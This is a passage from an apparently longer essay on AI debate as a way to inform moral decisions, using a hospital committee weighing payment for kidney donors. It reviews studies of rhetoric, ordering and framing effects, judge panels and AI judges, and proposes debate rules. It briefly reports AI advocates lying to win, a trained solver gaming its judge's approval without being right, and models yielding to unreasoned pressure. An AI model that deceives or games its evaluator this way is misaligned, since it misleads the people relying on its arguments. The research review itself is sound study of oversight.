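| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points |
| Length | Added another reason and the facts behind it | 11.1 points |

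Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Judges chose that side about 59 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if they had ignored the techniques. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Fewer than 80 people judged debates with each one, so the estimates are too uncertain to rank the techniques.

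The researchers kept an altered debate only if the change had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only changes that had already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might move people less. But training advocates against an AI judge applies the same kind of selection far more often, so trained advocates could move people by more than 8.6 points.

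The opponent also had no chance to expose the technique, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. An opponent that could see the jargon might have translated it into plain words, and the judge might then have held the jargon against the side that used it. The experiment shows that these techniques can work in a debate, but it doesn't test whether an equally able opponent would cancel their effect.

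Length is also a doubtful example of rhetoric, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason, and judges who found them more convincing may have been responding to it.

The techniques may have helped only the second speaker. The first speaker won 71 percent of the plain debates, 67 percent of those in which it used a technique, and 50 percent of those in which the second speaker used one. This difference between the speakers could be due to chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates.

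### Noticing the technique

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who had read an altered debate, 30 percent correctly identified the side that used the technique, and 11 percent identified the technique. The judges weren't much good at telling whether a debate had been altered, since 55 percent reported bias in the altered debates and 49 percent reported it in the unaltered ones.

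Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique had voted for that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Noticing the technique may have protected them. But they identified the side only after voting, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Noticing the technique did not make judges more accurate. Those who identified the side that used it were right 52 percent of the time, and those who did not were right 51 percent of the time. This makes sense because the right side in the experiment used tricks as often as the wrong side. It is also a problem for moral debates, because a committee member who notices that the advocate for paying kidney donors uses jargon to obscure the argument learns something about the advocate but very little about whether payment is right.

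Judges who said they already knew the technique went along with it as often as those who did not, and experience judging debates did not reliably protect them from it. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the advocate using the technique.

Judges who cited physical evidence, such as the heel marks, to explain their verdicts were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for judges who gave other explanations. Most of that difference came from the necklace story, where the physical evidence pointed to the thief. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did somewhat worse than the others. They were also no less likely to side with the advocate using a technique. Relying on physical evidence may therefore make judges more accurate when the evidence is good,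 without making them harder to sway.

### Speaking first

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the advocate with the true answer spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, 75 percent compared with 32 percent. If speaking order caused these gaps, it mattered more than any of the techniques.

The design makes an order effect hard to establish, because the order never changed within a story. The true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Any difference in difficulty between the pairs of stories would look like an order effect.

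| Story | True side spoke | Correct verdicts by people who explained them | Correct verdicts by six AI judges, plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The two stories in which the true side spoke second differ by 22 points, so difficulty varied a good deal. If order made no difference and the stories differed only in difficulty, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest both ended up in the group where the true side spoke first. Liu and colleagues report a probability of less than one in a thousand, but their calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent even though they concern only four stories.

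The AI judges did better on the two stories that people found harder, which is a slight reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything. However, the AI judges may have their own order effect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that its AI judge favored the second speaker, which would produce this pattern. Researchers would need to run each story in both orders to separate the effects of difficulty and order.

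If the effect is real, a designer can have half the judges hear the true side first and half hear it second, so that neither side benefits overall. But at the rates from this experiment, the judges would then be right only about 52 percent of the time (the average of 63 and 41), barely better than a coin toss.

Khan's judges did far better than those in the detective experiment, but they had verified quotations, and nobody had picked the wrong answers in their debates for having misled other readers. The detective experiment had no group that heard a lone adviser, so we can't tell from it whether debate was worse than hearing one adviser. For the kidney question, a designer could make the procedure fair by balancing the order, without knowing which group its judges would resemble.

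### Describing one outcome in two ways

People's answers to a moral question may depend on how the choice is described. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

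Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups had the same choice. Yet 72 percent of the group told how many would be saved preferred the certain outcome, compared with 22 percent of the group told how many would die.

Advocates could use framing in a debate about paying people for kidneys. Around 300 people a year die on the British waiting list. If payment would prevent 100 of those deaths, the advocate for payment can truthfully say that it would save 100 people a year, and the opponent can just as truthfully say that 200 a year would still die.

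*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each person only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size would mean roughly 60 percent support with one wording and 40 percent with the other. The effect in the original disease experiment was much larger, about 1.2 standard deviations by the same measure.

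Even 0.50 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and the small experiments in this collection reported suspiciously large ones. When McDonald and colleagues estimated the results of the missing studies and added them, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 55 percent support compared with 45. That figure is uncertain too, since nobody knows what the unpublished studies found. Before this correction, the effect was about as large when no lives were at stake and when the participants were not students, so it isn't specific to students judging epidemic scenarios.

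Most of these people saw only one wording, as they would with a single adviser. A judge in a debate would probably hear both, and experiments by Chong and Druckman suggest that strong opposing frames largely cancel each other out. The order in which the judge hears them may still matter.

### Trained philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. If training protects anyone from these effects, it should protect the philosophers, who discuss such cases for a living. Defenders of moral intuitions have often relied on this idea, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense.

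The philosophers in that study also seemed to change their principles to suit the order of the cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Sixty-two percent of philosophers who had read the cases in one order endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who had read them in the other.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone judged two versions of the runaway-trolley problem: diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and pushing or dropping someone into its path to save the five.

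Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Their average rating for diverting the vehicle was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Changing the order of two familiar examples moved the average rating for this act from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of pushing changed much less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

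People seem to have adjusted their second answer to fit their first. Only 24 percent gave diverting and pushing the same rating when diverting came first, compared with 45 percent when pushing came first. Philosophers who specialized in ethics showed no sign of resisting this effect. Among them, 26 percent rated the two acts the same when diverting came first, and 56 percent did when pushing came first. That change is bigger than the one among other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

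A change of this kind can be reasonable. Someone who thinks about pushing a man to his death may realize that diverting the vehicle also kills a person who did not agree to it, and may then judge diverting more harshly. But this explanation works poorly for philosophers, since 77 percent of them already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect and could hardly have learned anything new from the second case.

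The philosophers also judged problems like the disease problem. Among them, 79 percent chose the risky program when the wording mentioned deaths, compared with 32 percent when it mentioned people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Everyone then judged a second disaster with the opposite wording. Their answers moved toward those the first wording had produced, so the second wording had a weaker effect.

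Half the participants were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine other ways of describing the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case, but order and framing affected their judgments no less. This is evidence that a brief instruction to think carefully doesn't reduce these effects. It doesn't show whether much longer reflection would, such as a month of thought, an ethics committee's deliberations or the long process that Rawls described.

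This matters if the committee member checks her intuitions about kidneys against her intuitions about other cases. Suppose the advocate against payment first asks her about the mine that ruins its workers' lungs. She condemns it, and then feels she must also condemn paying for kidneys. If the other advocate had first asked about paying volunteers in drug trials, she might have approved of that and of paying for kidneys. Her views would be consistent either way, but they would depend on which advocate asked first.

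### Ease of reading

AI systems write smoothly, and psychologists have long suspected that people think better of whatever is easy to read. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, tested this on moral judgments by showing people descriptions of wrongdoing in clear or hard-to-read fonts. Participants rated an act as less wrong when its description was unexpectedly easy to read compared with the ones before it.

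Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, tried to repeat this finding in five studies with 694 people, varying the background, the font and the spaces between words, but none of the studies reproduced it. People's emotional reactions to the scenarios did strongly affect how wrong they thought the acts were.

Findings on how readability affects moral judgment are mixed. *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility* reports three experiments in which people judged corporate wrongdoing less harshly when the text was harder to read, roughly the opposite of the 2009 finding. *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas* reports that fonts affect which option people choose. A designer therefore has little reason to worry about fonts, and can easily give both advocates the same one.

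These experiments varied how the text looked, not how well it was written, so they can't show whether an AI's advantage in polished writing makes a moral argument more convincing. Readers' ratings in the debates run by Robinson and colleagues suggest that polish has some effect, but two AI advocates would both have it, so it should favor neither.

Repetition may be a more practical concern, because an advocate can easily repeat the same example in every speech. According to *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, people who repeatedly see the same report of wrongdoing find the report more believable but the act less wrong. An advocate who mentions the debtor selling a kidney in every round might convince the committee member that such sales would happen, but also make her mind them less.

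### Whether framing effects discredit moral intuitions

Philosophers disagree about what these effects imply. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used them to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. He argued that when equivalent wordings produce opposite judgments, at least one judgment is mistaken. If this happens often enough, the way people form those judgments is unreliable, and they should not trust them without independent confirmation.

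In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that about 80 percent of moral intuitions do not change with the wording, based on the experiments available at the time. On that view, intuitions are imperfect but fairly reliable.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to how she reached that figure. She took the difference between two groups who had read different wordings as the share of people whose judgment the wording changed. Suppose 60 percent of one group approve of a policy and 40 percent of the other do. By her method, the wording changed the judgment of 20 percent of people, and the other 80 percent would give the same answer either way. But the difference would also be 20 points if 30 percent would approve only with the first wording and 10 percent only with the second, and then the wording would have decided the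 answer for 40 percent. The difference between groups is therefore only the minimum share of people affected.

To find out how many people change their judgment when the framing changes, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. But people who see both versions may notice the similarity and try to be consistent, so this method has its own bias.

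Another defense of intuitions is that the two wordings don't mean the same thing. Readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and if so, choosing differently would be sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts on framing should know that the numbers are meant to be exact, but philosophers who claimed that expertise showed effects just as large. The defense is more plausible for "buying organs" and "compensating donors", since opponents of payment deny that these mean the same thing.

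Demaree-Cotton's figure would be reassuring for questions on which most people agree. If 90 percent of a committee oppose taking kidneys from prisoners, a shift of ten points won't change the result. Whether to pay donors is a much closer question. Suppose each member of an 11-person committee has a 55 percent chance of approving payment with one wording and a 45 percent chance with the other, a difference about the size of the corrected average effect. If they vote independently, a majority approves payment 63 percent of the time with the first wording and 37 percent with the second. Wording affects the result most on questions that divide people, which are the ones anyone would want debated.

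Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that people need to support their moral judgments with reasons, not that they should abandon them. A debate can supply reasons, but those reasons rest on principles, and order may affect the principles too. The evidence for that is mixed. The later study of philosophers did not reproduce the effect of order on support for the doctrine of double effect, which 59 percent endorsed after one order and 62 percent after the other. But it did find that philosophers' opinions about harming someone face to face depended on which version of the trolley problem they had read.

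Framing may affect some moral judgments less than others. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's views about which features of a case matter morally. If that holds more widely, the advocates' wording would influence the committee member less when she judges whether a donor's poverty matters than when she judges whether payment is wrong. It could still influence how much she thinks the donor's poverty matters.

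## Judges with strong prior views, and panels of judges

The philosophers in the trolley experiments gave quick answers to imaginary cases. One of the committee member's colleagues may have spent twenty years opposing payments to kidney donors before hearing either advocate. Most debate experiments can't show how he would respond, because they used stories that the judges had never read. But two recent studies chose judges based on what they already believed.

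### Judges recruited for their beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about matters such as COVID-19 vaccines and masks. They judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, though chance could explain the difference between the groups. Even the skeptics did slightly better with debate, although Irving and Askell had feared it would harm judges who welcome whatever confirms their bias.

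On the COVID-19 claims, debate seems to have made confident judges less likely to change their minds than consultancy did, at least when they were right. Among judges who began at least 70 percent confident in the right answer, 27 percent switched to the wrong one after a consultancy, compared with 13 percent after a debate. Among those at least that confident in the wrong answer, 42 percent corrected themselves after a consultancy and 33 percent after a debate, which is not a significant difference. If the colleague still opposes payment after a debate, nobody can tell whether the debate preserved a sound view or failed to correct a mistaken one.

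Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

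*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on scientific topics they had weaker beliefs about. The researchers first asked about a general topic, such as whether anyone had built a supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a false belief. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, read the arguments and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after).

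The people who read debates happened to start ten points lower, so some of their gain may be a return to the average. After reading the arguments, they were about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group. With roughly 100 people per condition, that gap by itself could be due to chance. The result is more convincing alongside the COVID-19 study, which found the same advantage for debate among people with stronger beliefs.

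### Combining several judges

The same researchers grouped their human judges after the fact to see how they would have done by voting. Majority votes were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

Most of that improvement came from the debates. Individual judges in the combined sample were right about 61 percent of the time after reading a debate. Majority voting added one or two percentage points, and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups. If so, weighting produced only two more correct verdicts than a simple majority.

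Discussion did not make judges more accurate. In a separate condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterward. One likely reason is that they had all read the same debate on an unfamiliar topic, so they had little to tell each other. Discussion may help an ethics committee more, because a nurse from the dialysis ward and a member who once donated a kidney know things that neither the advocates nor their colleagues do.

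### Why a vote can beat a discussion

The mathematical case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose three judges must decide whether payment would increase the number of donors, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648.$$

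Three judges are therefore right about 65 percent of the time, 11 judges 75 percent and 101 judges 98 percent. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, as they do when people guess the number of marbles in a jar.

Discussion can destroy that independence. If two of the three judges defer to whoever speaks first, the panel is right only as often as the first speaker, 60 percent of the time. Discussion hurts when judges mostly learn each other's opinions, though it helps when they exchange evidence.

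AI panels in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* showed this kind of conformity. The researchers instructed some AI judges to begin with a true belief and others with a false one, so either belief could have a one-vote majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25 percent of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 percent of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 percent of minority judges changed their answer, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

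Minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they were more confident.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The pattern reversed in the diverse panels, which mixed different models and personas, but the contrast between identical and diverse panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent. The identical judges may have kept their false beliefs because they gave more weight to instructions that contradicted what they had learned. If so, we can learn little from this result about how people defend a mistaken conviction.

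### When the judges share an error

Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding judges makes a panel less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a panel of 11 deciding by majority vote has a 25 percent chance.

A panel can have this problem on some questions even if its members are right more often than not overall. Suppose everyone on the committee works in a transplant hospital. They have watched patients die on the waiting list but have never met a person in debt who is thinking of selling a kidney. Their experience helps them on 70 percent of questions, and each is right 75 percent of the time on those. It misleads them on the other 30 percent, where each is right only 25 percent of the time. Each member is still right 60 percent of the time overall.

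| Judges | All errors independent | With the shared blind spot | On questions where experience misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 16% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 3% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | Almost 0% |

The panel can't be right more than 70 percent of the time, however many such judges the hospital adds. When the judges' experience misleads them, a single judge is right a quarter of the time, but a large panel is almost always wrong. The hospital can't identify these cases from the size of the majority, because about three-quarters of the members agree whether or not their experience misleads them.

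In the AI experiments, expanding the panels from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy under any method, whether the judges voted or talked.

### What a majority means on a moral question

Suppose the committee votes seven to four to pay donors. A moral realist can treat this as evidence that payment is right if the members tend to be right about such questions and their errors are mostly independent. An experimenter could test these conditions on the factual parts of the question, but nobody can test them on whether the offer wrongs a poor donor, so Condorcet's jury theorem gives no reason to trust the seven over the four on that part. If most people's intuitions about poverty were worse than chance, the theorem would support the four just as strongly.

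An anti-realist believes there is no independent moral fact for the vote to track, but can still learn from it which policy most panel members accept after hearing both sides. Their agreement matters more if they started out disagreeing. Agreement between a surgeon who wants more kidneys for transplant and a campaigner against poverty is harder to attribute to a shared prejudice than agreement between two surgeons.

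Majority rule can also be a fair way to decide when people still disagree. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. On this view, the four who lost have a reason to accept the decision but not to think they were mistaken. But the fairness extends only to voters. Eleven hospital employees can treat one another as equals while deciding what to offer people in debt who have no vote.

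Confidence-weighted voting was the most accurate method in the human experiment, but it fits this idea of fairness badly. If two members oppose payment for kidneys with a confidence of 40 each and one supports it with a confidence of 90, the single supporter wins. There was some reason to allow this on the scientific questions, where judges who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time. But in the detective-story debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. On the kidney question, the most confident member may be confident because of a personal stake, such as a brother on dialysis.

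A panel's majority vote is neither evidence of the right answer nor a fair decision if one advocate won by skill alone and the hospital chose members who were likely to approve.

### AI systems as moral judges

AI judges would let the hospital hold hundreds of debates for the price of one committee meeting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges with personas modeled on people judged factual claims correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges and 69.8 percent for AI judges without personas. But the models may have learned some of the answers in training, and there is no agreed answer for them to learn on whether to pay donors.

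AI judges' moral verdicts also depend heavily on how a case is presented. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, then changed the posts while keeping the moral conflict the same.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
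| Telling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |

The small edits changed about as many verdicts as repeating the question, but the other changes had much larger effects. Verdicts were least stable when blame was hard to assign. When a model had first found nobody at fault, changes to the post altered its verdict 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it had blamed the other person. Disputes worth debating are more likely to resemble these unstable cases.

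In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, although a reader might infer something about his attitude from his certainty. The models in this study are old, but four models built to reason at length also changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the format of the question changed.

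A designer can use the same format for every debate so that neither advocate benefits from a change in format, but the verdict may still depend on which format the designer chose.

Pressure without any argument can also change AI verdicts. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored a particular answer. On factual questions, the models switched from wrong to right at an average rate of 40 percent and from right to wrong at 32 percent. On moral questions, both rates were about 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions.

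That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With first answers so close to chance, there was little reason to expect their changes to track the benchmark. The experiment shows that an endorsement given without reasons often changed moral verdicts, though GPT-4o, which did best of the nine on factual questions, changed only about 14 percent of its answers. Telling the models to judge independently more than halved the average rate at which they changed their answers, while asking them to reason first raised it to 51 percent. In a debate, an advocate could exploit this weakness by saying that most bioethicists agree with its position.

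AI judges also differ from people in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. The researchers paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, then asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They were equally accurate on questions of value and questions of fact.

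People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave more weight to signs of credibility and apparently less to purely emotional appeals, though few replies relied on emotion alone. These differences don't make the models worse judges, since a reply can change someone's mind without being right. But a hospital can't use the models to predict how its committee will respond, and advocates trained to persuade AI judges may learn habits that don't suit people.

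Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another much more than with people. A panel of ten models may therefore add little more than a single model would. On a panel of people and AI models, the members would at least make different kinds of mistakes. In the 507-person study, though, people who discussed a debate with two AI models did not become significantly more accurate. For now, it is probably best to use AI judges for the factual parts of a dispute and leave the moral verdict to people.

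### Choosing a panel

For the kidney debate, the hospital should look first for people who are likely to make different errors. The panel should include doctors, past donors, patients and people who have been in serious debt, with some who start on each side. The member whose brother is on dialysis has experience that the others need to hear, so she could give evidence without voting.

A panel of eleven varied members is probably more useful than one of fifty people from the same hospital. If all the members hear the same debate, one unusually effective speech can mislead everyone. AI advocates are cheap enough that each small group of members can hear a separate debate, so a lucky phrase in one doesn't affect the other groups. Separate debates won't help if the advocates omit the same thing every time.

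Panel members should write down a verdict, their confidence and their main reason before they talk. They can then discuss the question and vote again, without having to reach a consensus. If the nurse tells them something new about dialysis, the second vote may be better informed. If several people switch but can't give a new reason, the first vote deserves more weight.

The committee should report its vote before the debate as well as after it. Suppose its 12 members start evenly split. Four opponents then come to accept payment and one supporter turns against it, so the final vote is nine to three in favor. If the committee had started at nine to three and nobody had changed their mind, the final vote would have been the same.

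It should also report the votes on each part of the question, because they can conflict with the overall verdict. Suppose three members agree to approve payment only if it would save lives and would not exploit donors. The first thinks it passes both tests. The second thinks it would save lives but exploit donors, and the third thinks it would do neither. Two members think payment would save lives and two think it would not exploit donors, but they reject it by two votes to one because only the first thinks it passes both tests. If the hospital announced only the rejection, nobody would know that a majority thought payment passed each test.

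## Rules that favor reasons over rhetoric

Even a well-chosen panel can judge only what the advocates present, so the hospital also needs rules for how the advocates argue. Researchers have tested some rules with people and others only with AI models, and several are still only proposals.

### Turns, length and evidence

Simultaneous turns stop an advocate from gaining an advantage by speaking last. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both advocates wrote each round's speech at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. The researchers also made a second version of every debate with the speeches in the opposite order. They chose this design because an AI judge in an earlier experiment had favored the second speaker. They did not compare it with alternating turns, so it is unclear how much it helped the human judges. Simultaneous turns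 also mean that each advocate answers the other a round late. A committee with time for only one round might hear one speech about Israel and another about debtors, with neither advocate answering the other.

Length limits stop an advocate from winning just by saying more, and the evidence for them is better. They helped to remove the AI's lead over human experts in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and they stopped the mathematics critic trained by Kenton and colleagues from winning almost every debate. On a moral question, though, a length limit favors whichever case is quicker to state. An advocate can say "patients are dying" in three words but needs a paragraph to explain how a market might change the meaning of a gift. Limiting each advocate to three claims, with room to explain them, might be fairer than a tight word limit.

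Verified quotations stop advocates from inventing evidence, but advocates can still choose it poorly. When judges in the debates run by Khan and colleagues picked the wrong answer, it was usually because the advocate for the right answer had chosen poor quotations, even though the story often contained a sentence that would have settled the matter. Michael and colleagues also found at least one debate in which the advocate for the right answer lied because lying seemed the best way to win.

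A designer could therefore assign fact-finding to a separate AI instead of the advocates. This AI would assemble a record before the debate, let both sides add to it, and check every factual claim against it. Nobody seems to have tested this in a debate. The setup would also give that AI influence over the moral question, because a record that covers the waiting list but not household debt favors one side.

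### What counts as an answer

Rules about replies can change how much a judge learns. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) showed this with a small model in *Debates and Decisions*. Five equally weighted considerations each favor one of two sides, and the right verdict goes to the side with at least three. The advocates know which side each consideration favors, but the judge doesn't and has time to hear only two. Advocates cannot lie, and they raise only points in their own favor. The considerations can be split between the two sides in 32 ways, so we can count how many lead to a wrong verdict.

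Suppose the judge hears only the advocate for payment and agrees whenever it can present two points. She is wrong in the ten cases where it has exactly two. She does better if she sorts the five considerations into a group of three and a group of two, and requires two points from the same group. An advocate with three good points can always provide them, but an advocate with only two often can't, so she makes only four errors. The table shows the result of the best possible rule for each procedure.

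| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One advocate presents two points | 4 |
| Both advocates present one point at the same time | 5 |
| One advocate presents a point and the other replies | 3 |
| The same, but the first advocate may concede a point instead | 0 |

Under the best rule for replies, only certain points defeat a given opening. For example, if the first speaker opens with the first consideration, only the second defeats it. If the opponent replies with anything else, the judge learns from that reply and can also infer that the second consideration favors the first speaker.

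People seem to reason this way already. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how best to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok. The students could cite an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. All four were equally relevant, but half the students chose Manila, the city closest to Bangkok. Someone who cites Brussels instead seems to admit that evidence from Manila would not have helped.

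*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives advocates a practical version of this rule. They must address every major opposing argument, and any argument they drop counts as conceded. This would help the judge interpret an advocate's silence about dignity. But an advocate could exploit the rule by raising forty minor points, so it works only with a limit on the number of claims.

The model also counts against fully simultaneous debate, since a speaker's reply can't reveal anything about a point the speaker hasn't heard. Simultaneous openings followed by alternating replies, which Michael and colleagues used, seem a sensible compromise, as long as the hospital balances the order of replies across the panel.

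The perfect score in the last row is only limited cause for optimism, because the best rules in the model are hard to explain. An easy-to-state rule, such as answering a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, produced seven errors, more than listening to one speaker under a good rule. The model also gives every consideration equal weight, but much of the dispute over the kidney question is about how much weight each consideration should get.

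### Questions and concessions

Cross-examination targets advocates who change what they mean. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates in which people argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters made vague statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination counters this with an AI advocate by saving a copy of it whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of how the debate has developed since. The advocate must therefore settle on a meaning from the start or risk contradicting itself.

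Human debaters cannot be copied for cross-examination, so Barnes and Christiano proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They developed their rules by trial and error, not by controlled comparison. On moral questions, cross-examination may penalize honest vagueness, because an advocate can have a good argument about exploitation without a definition of it that covers every case.

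They also had a rule for speeches that mislead even though every claim in them is true, as the two kidney speeches did. The opponent may dispute whether the claims together support the conclusion, instead of disputing any single claim.

Some confusion comes from the wording of the question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 wrong verdicts on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest advocate had interpreted it in its own favor. Barnes and Christiano let debaters consult a "question-definer", who explained the wording without seeing the debate. In a debate about compensating kidney donors, the definer should settle only the details of the policy, such as the amount and who is eligible, and not whether "compensation" means "buying organs".

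Letting advocates concede points is meant to keep them from defending weak ones just because they have to. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, an advocate that concedes one point in effect claims three particular others, and the opponent wins by refuting any of them. This removes every error in the model. Real AI advocates may not concede even when they are allowed to, though. By the end of its training, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment rarely admitted that a solution was correct. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that debating models overestimate their chances of winning even against copies of themselves, where the average chance must be 50 percent.

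Scoring can reward advocates for expressing honest doubt, at least on factual claims. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98 percent likely to be true. If the closer estimate wins, an advocate who says 99.99 percent beats an honest one 98 times out of 100. They therefore used a scoring rule that penalizes a confident mistake far more than a cautious one. Like the formula for judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, this rule requires a known answer, so it can't be applied to the question of whether payment wrongs a donor.

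The judge should also be free to say that both sides are wrong, but this can favor the status quo. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* presents a theoretical model in which arguments against a position decide debates more effectively than arguments for one. An objection to both the status quo and a reform can still leave the status quo in place. This is another reason to make the judge name the policy she prefers when she rejects both sides. Someone should also argue against the present rules.

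### Removing style and scoring reasons

Another remedy for jargon and polish is to have a neutral AI rewrite both cases in the same plain language. Asking a judge to disregard style may not be enough. In a setup with no critic, Kenton and colleagues told their judge to "ignore persuasive language", but the solver still learned to win approval without being right.

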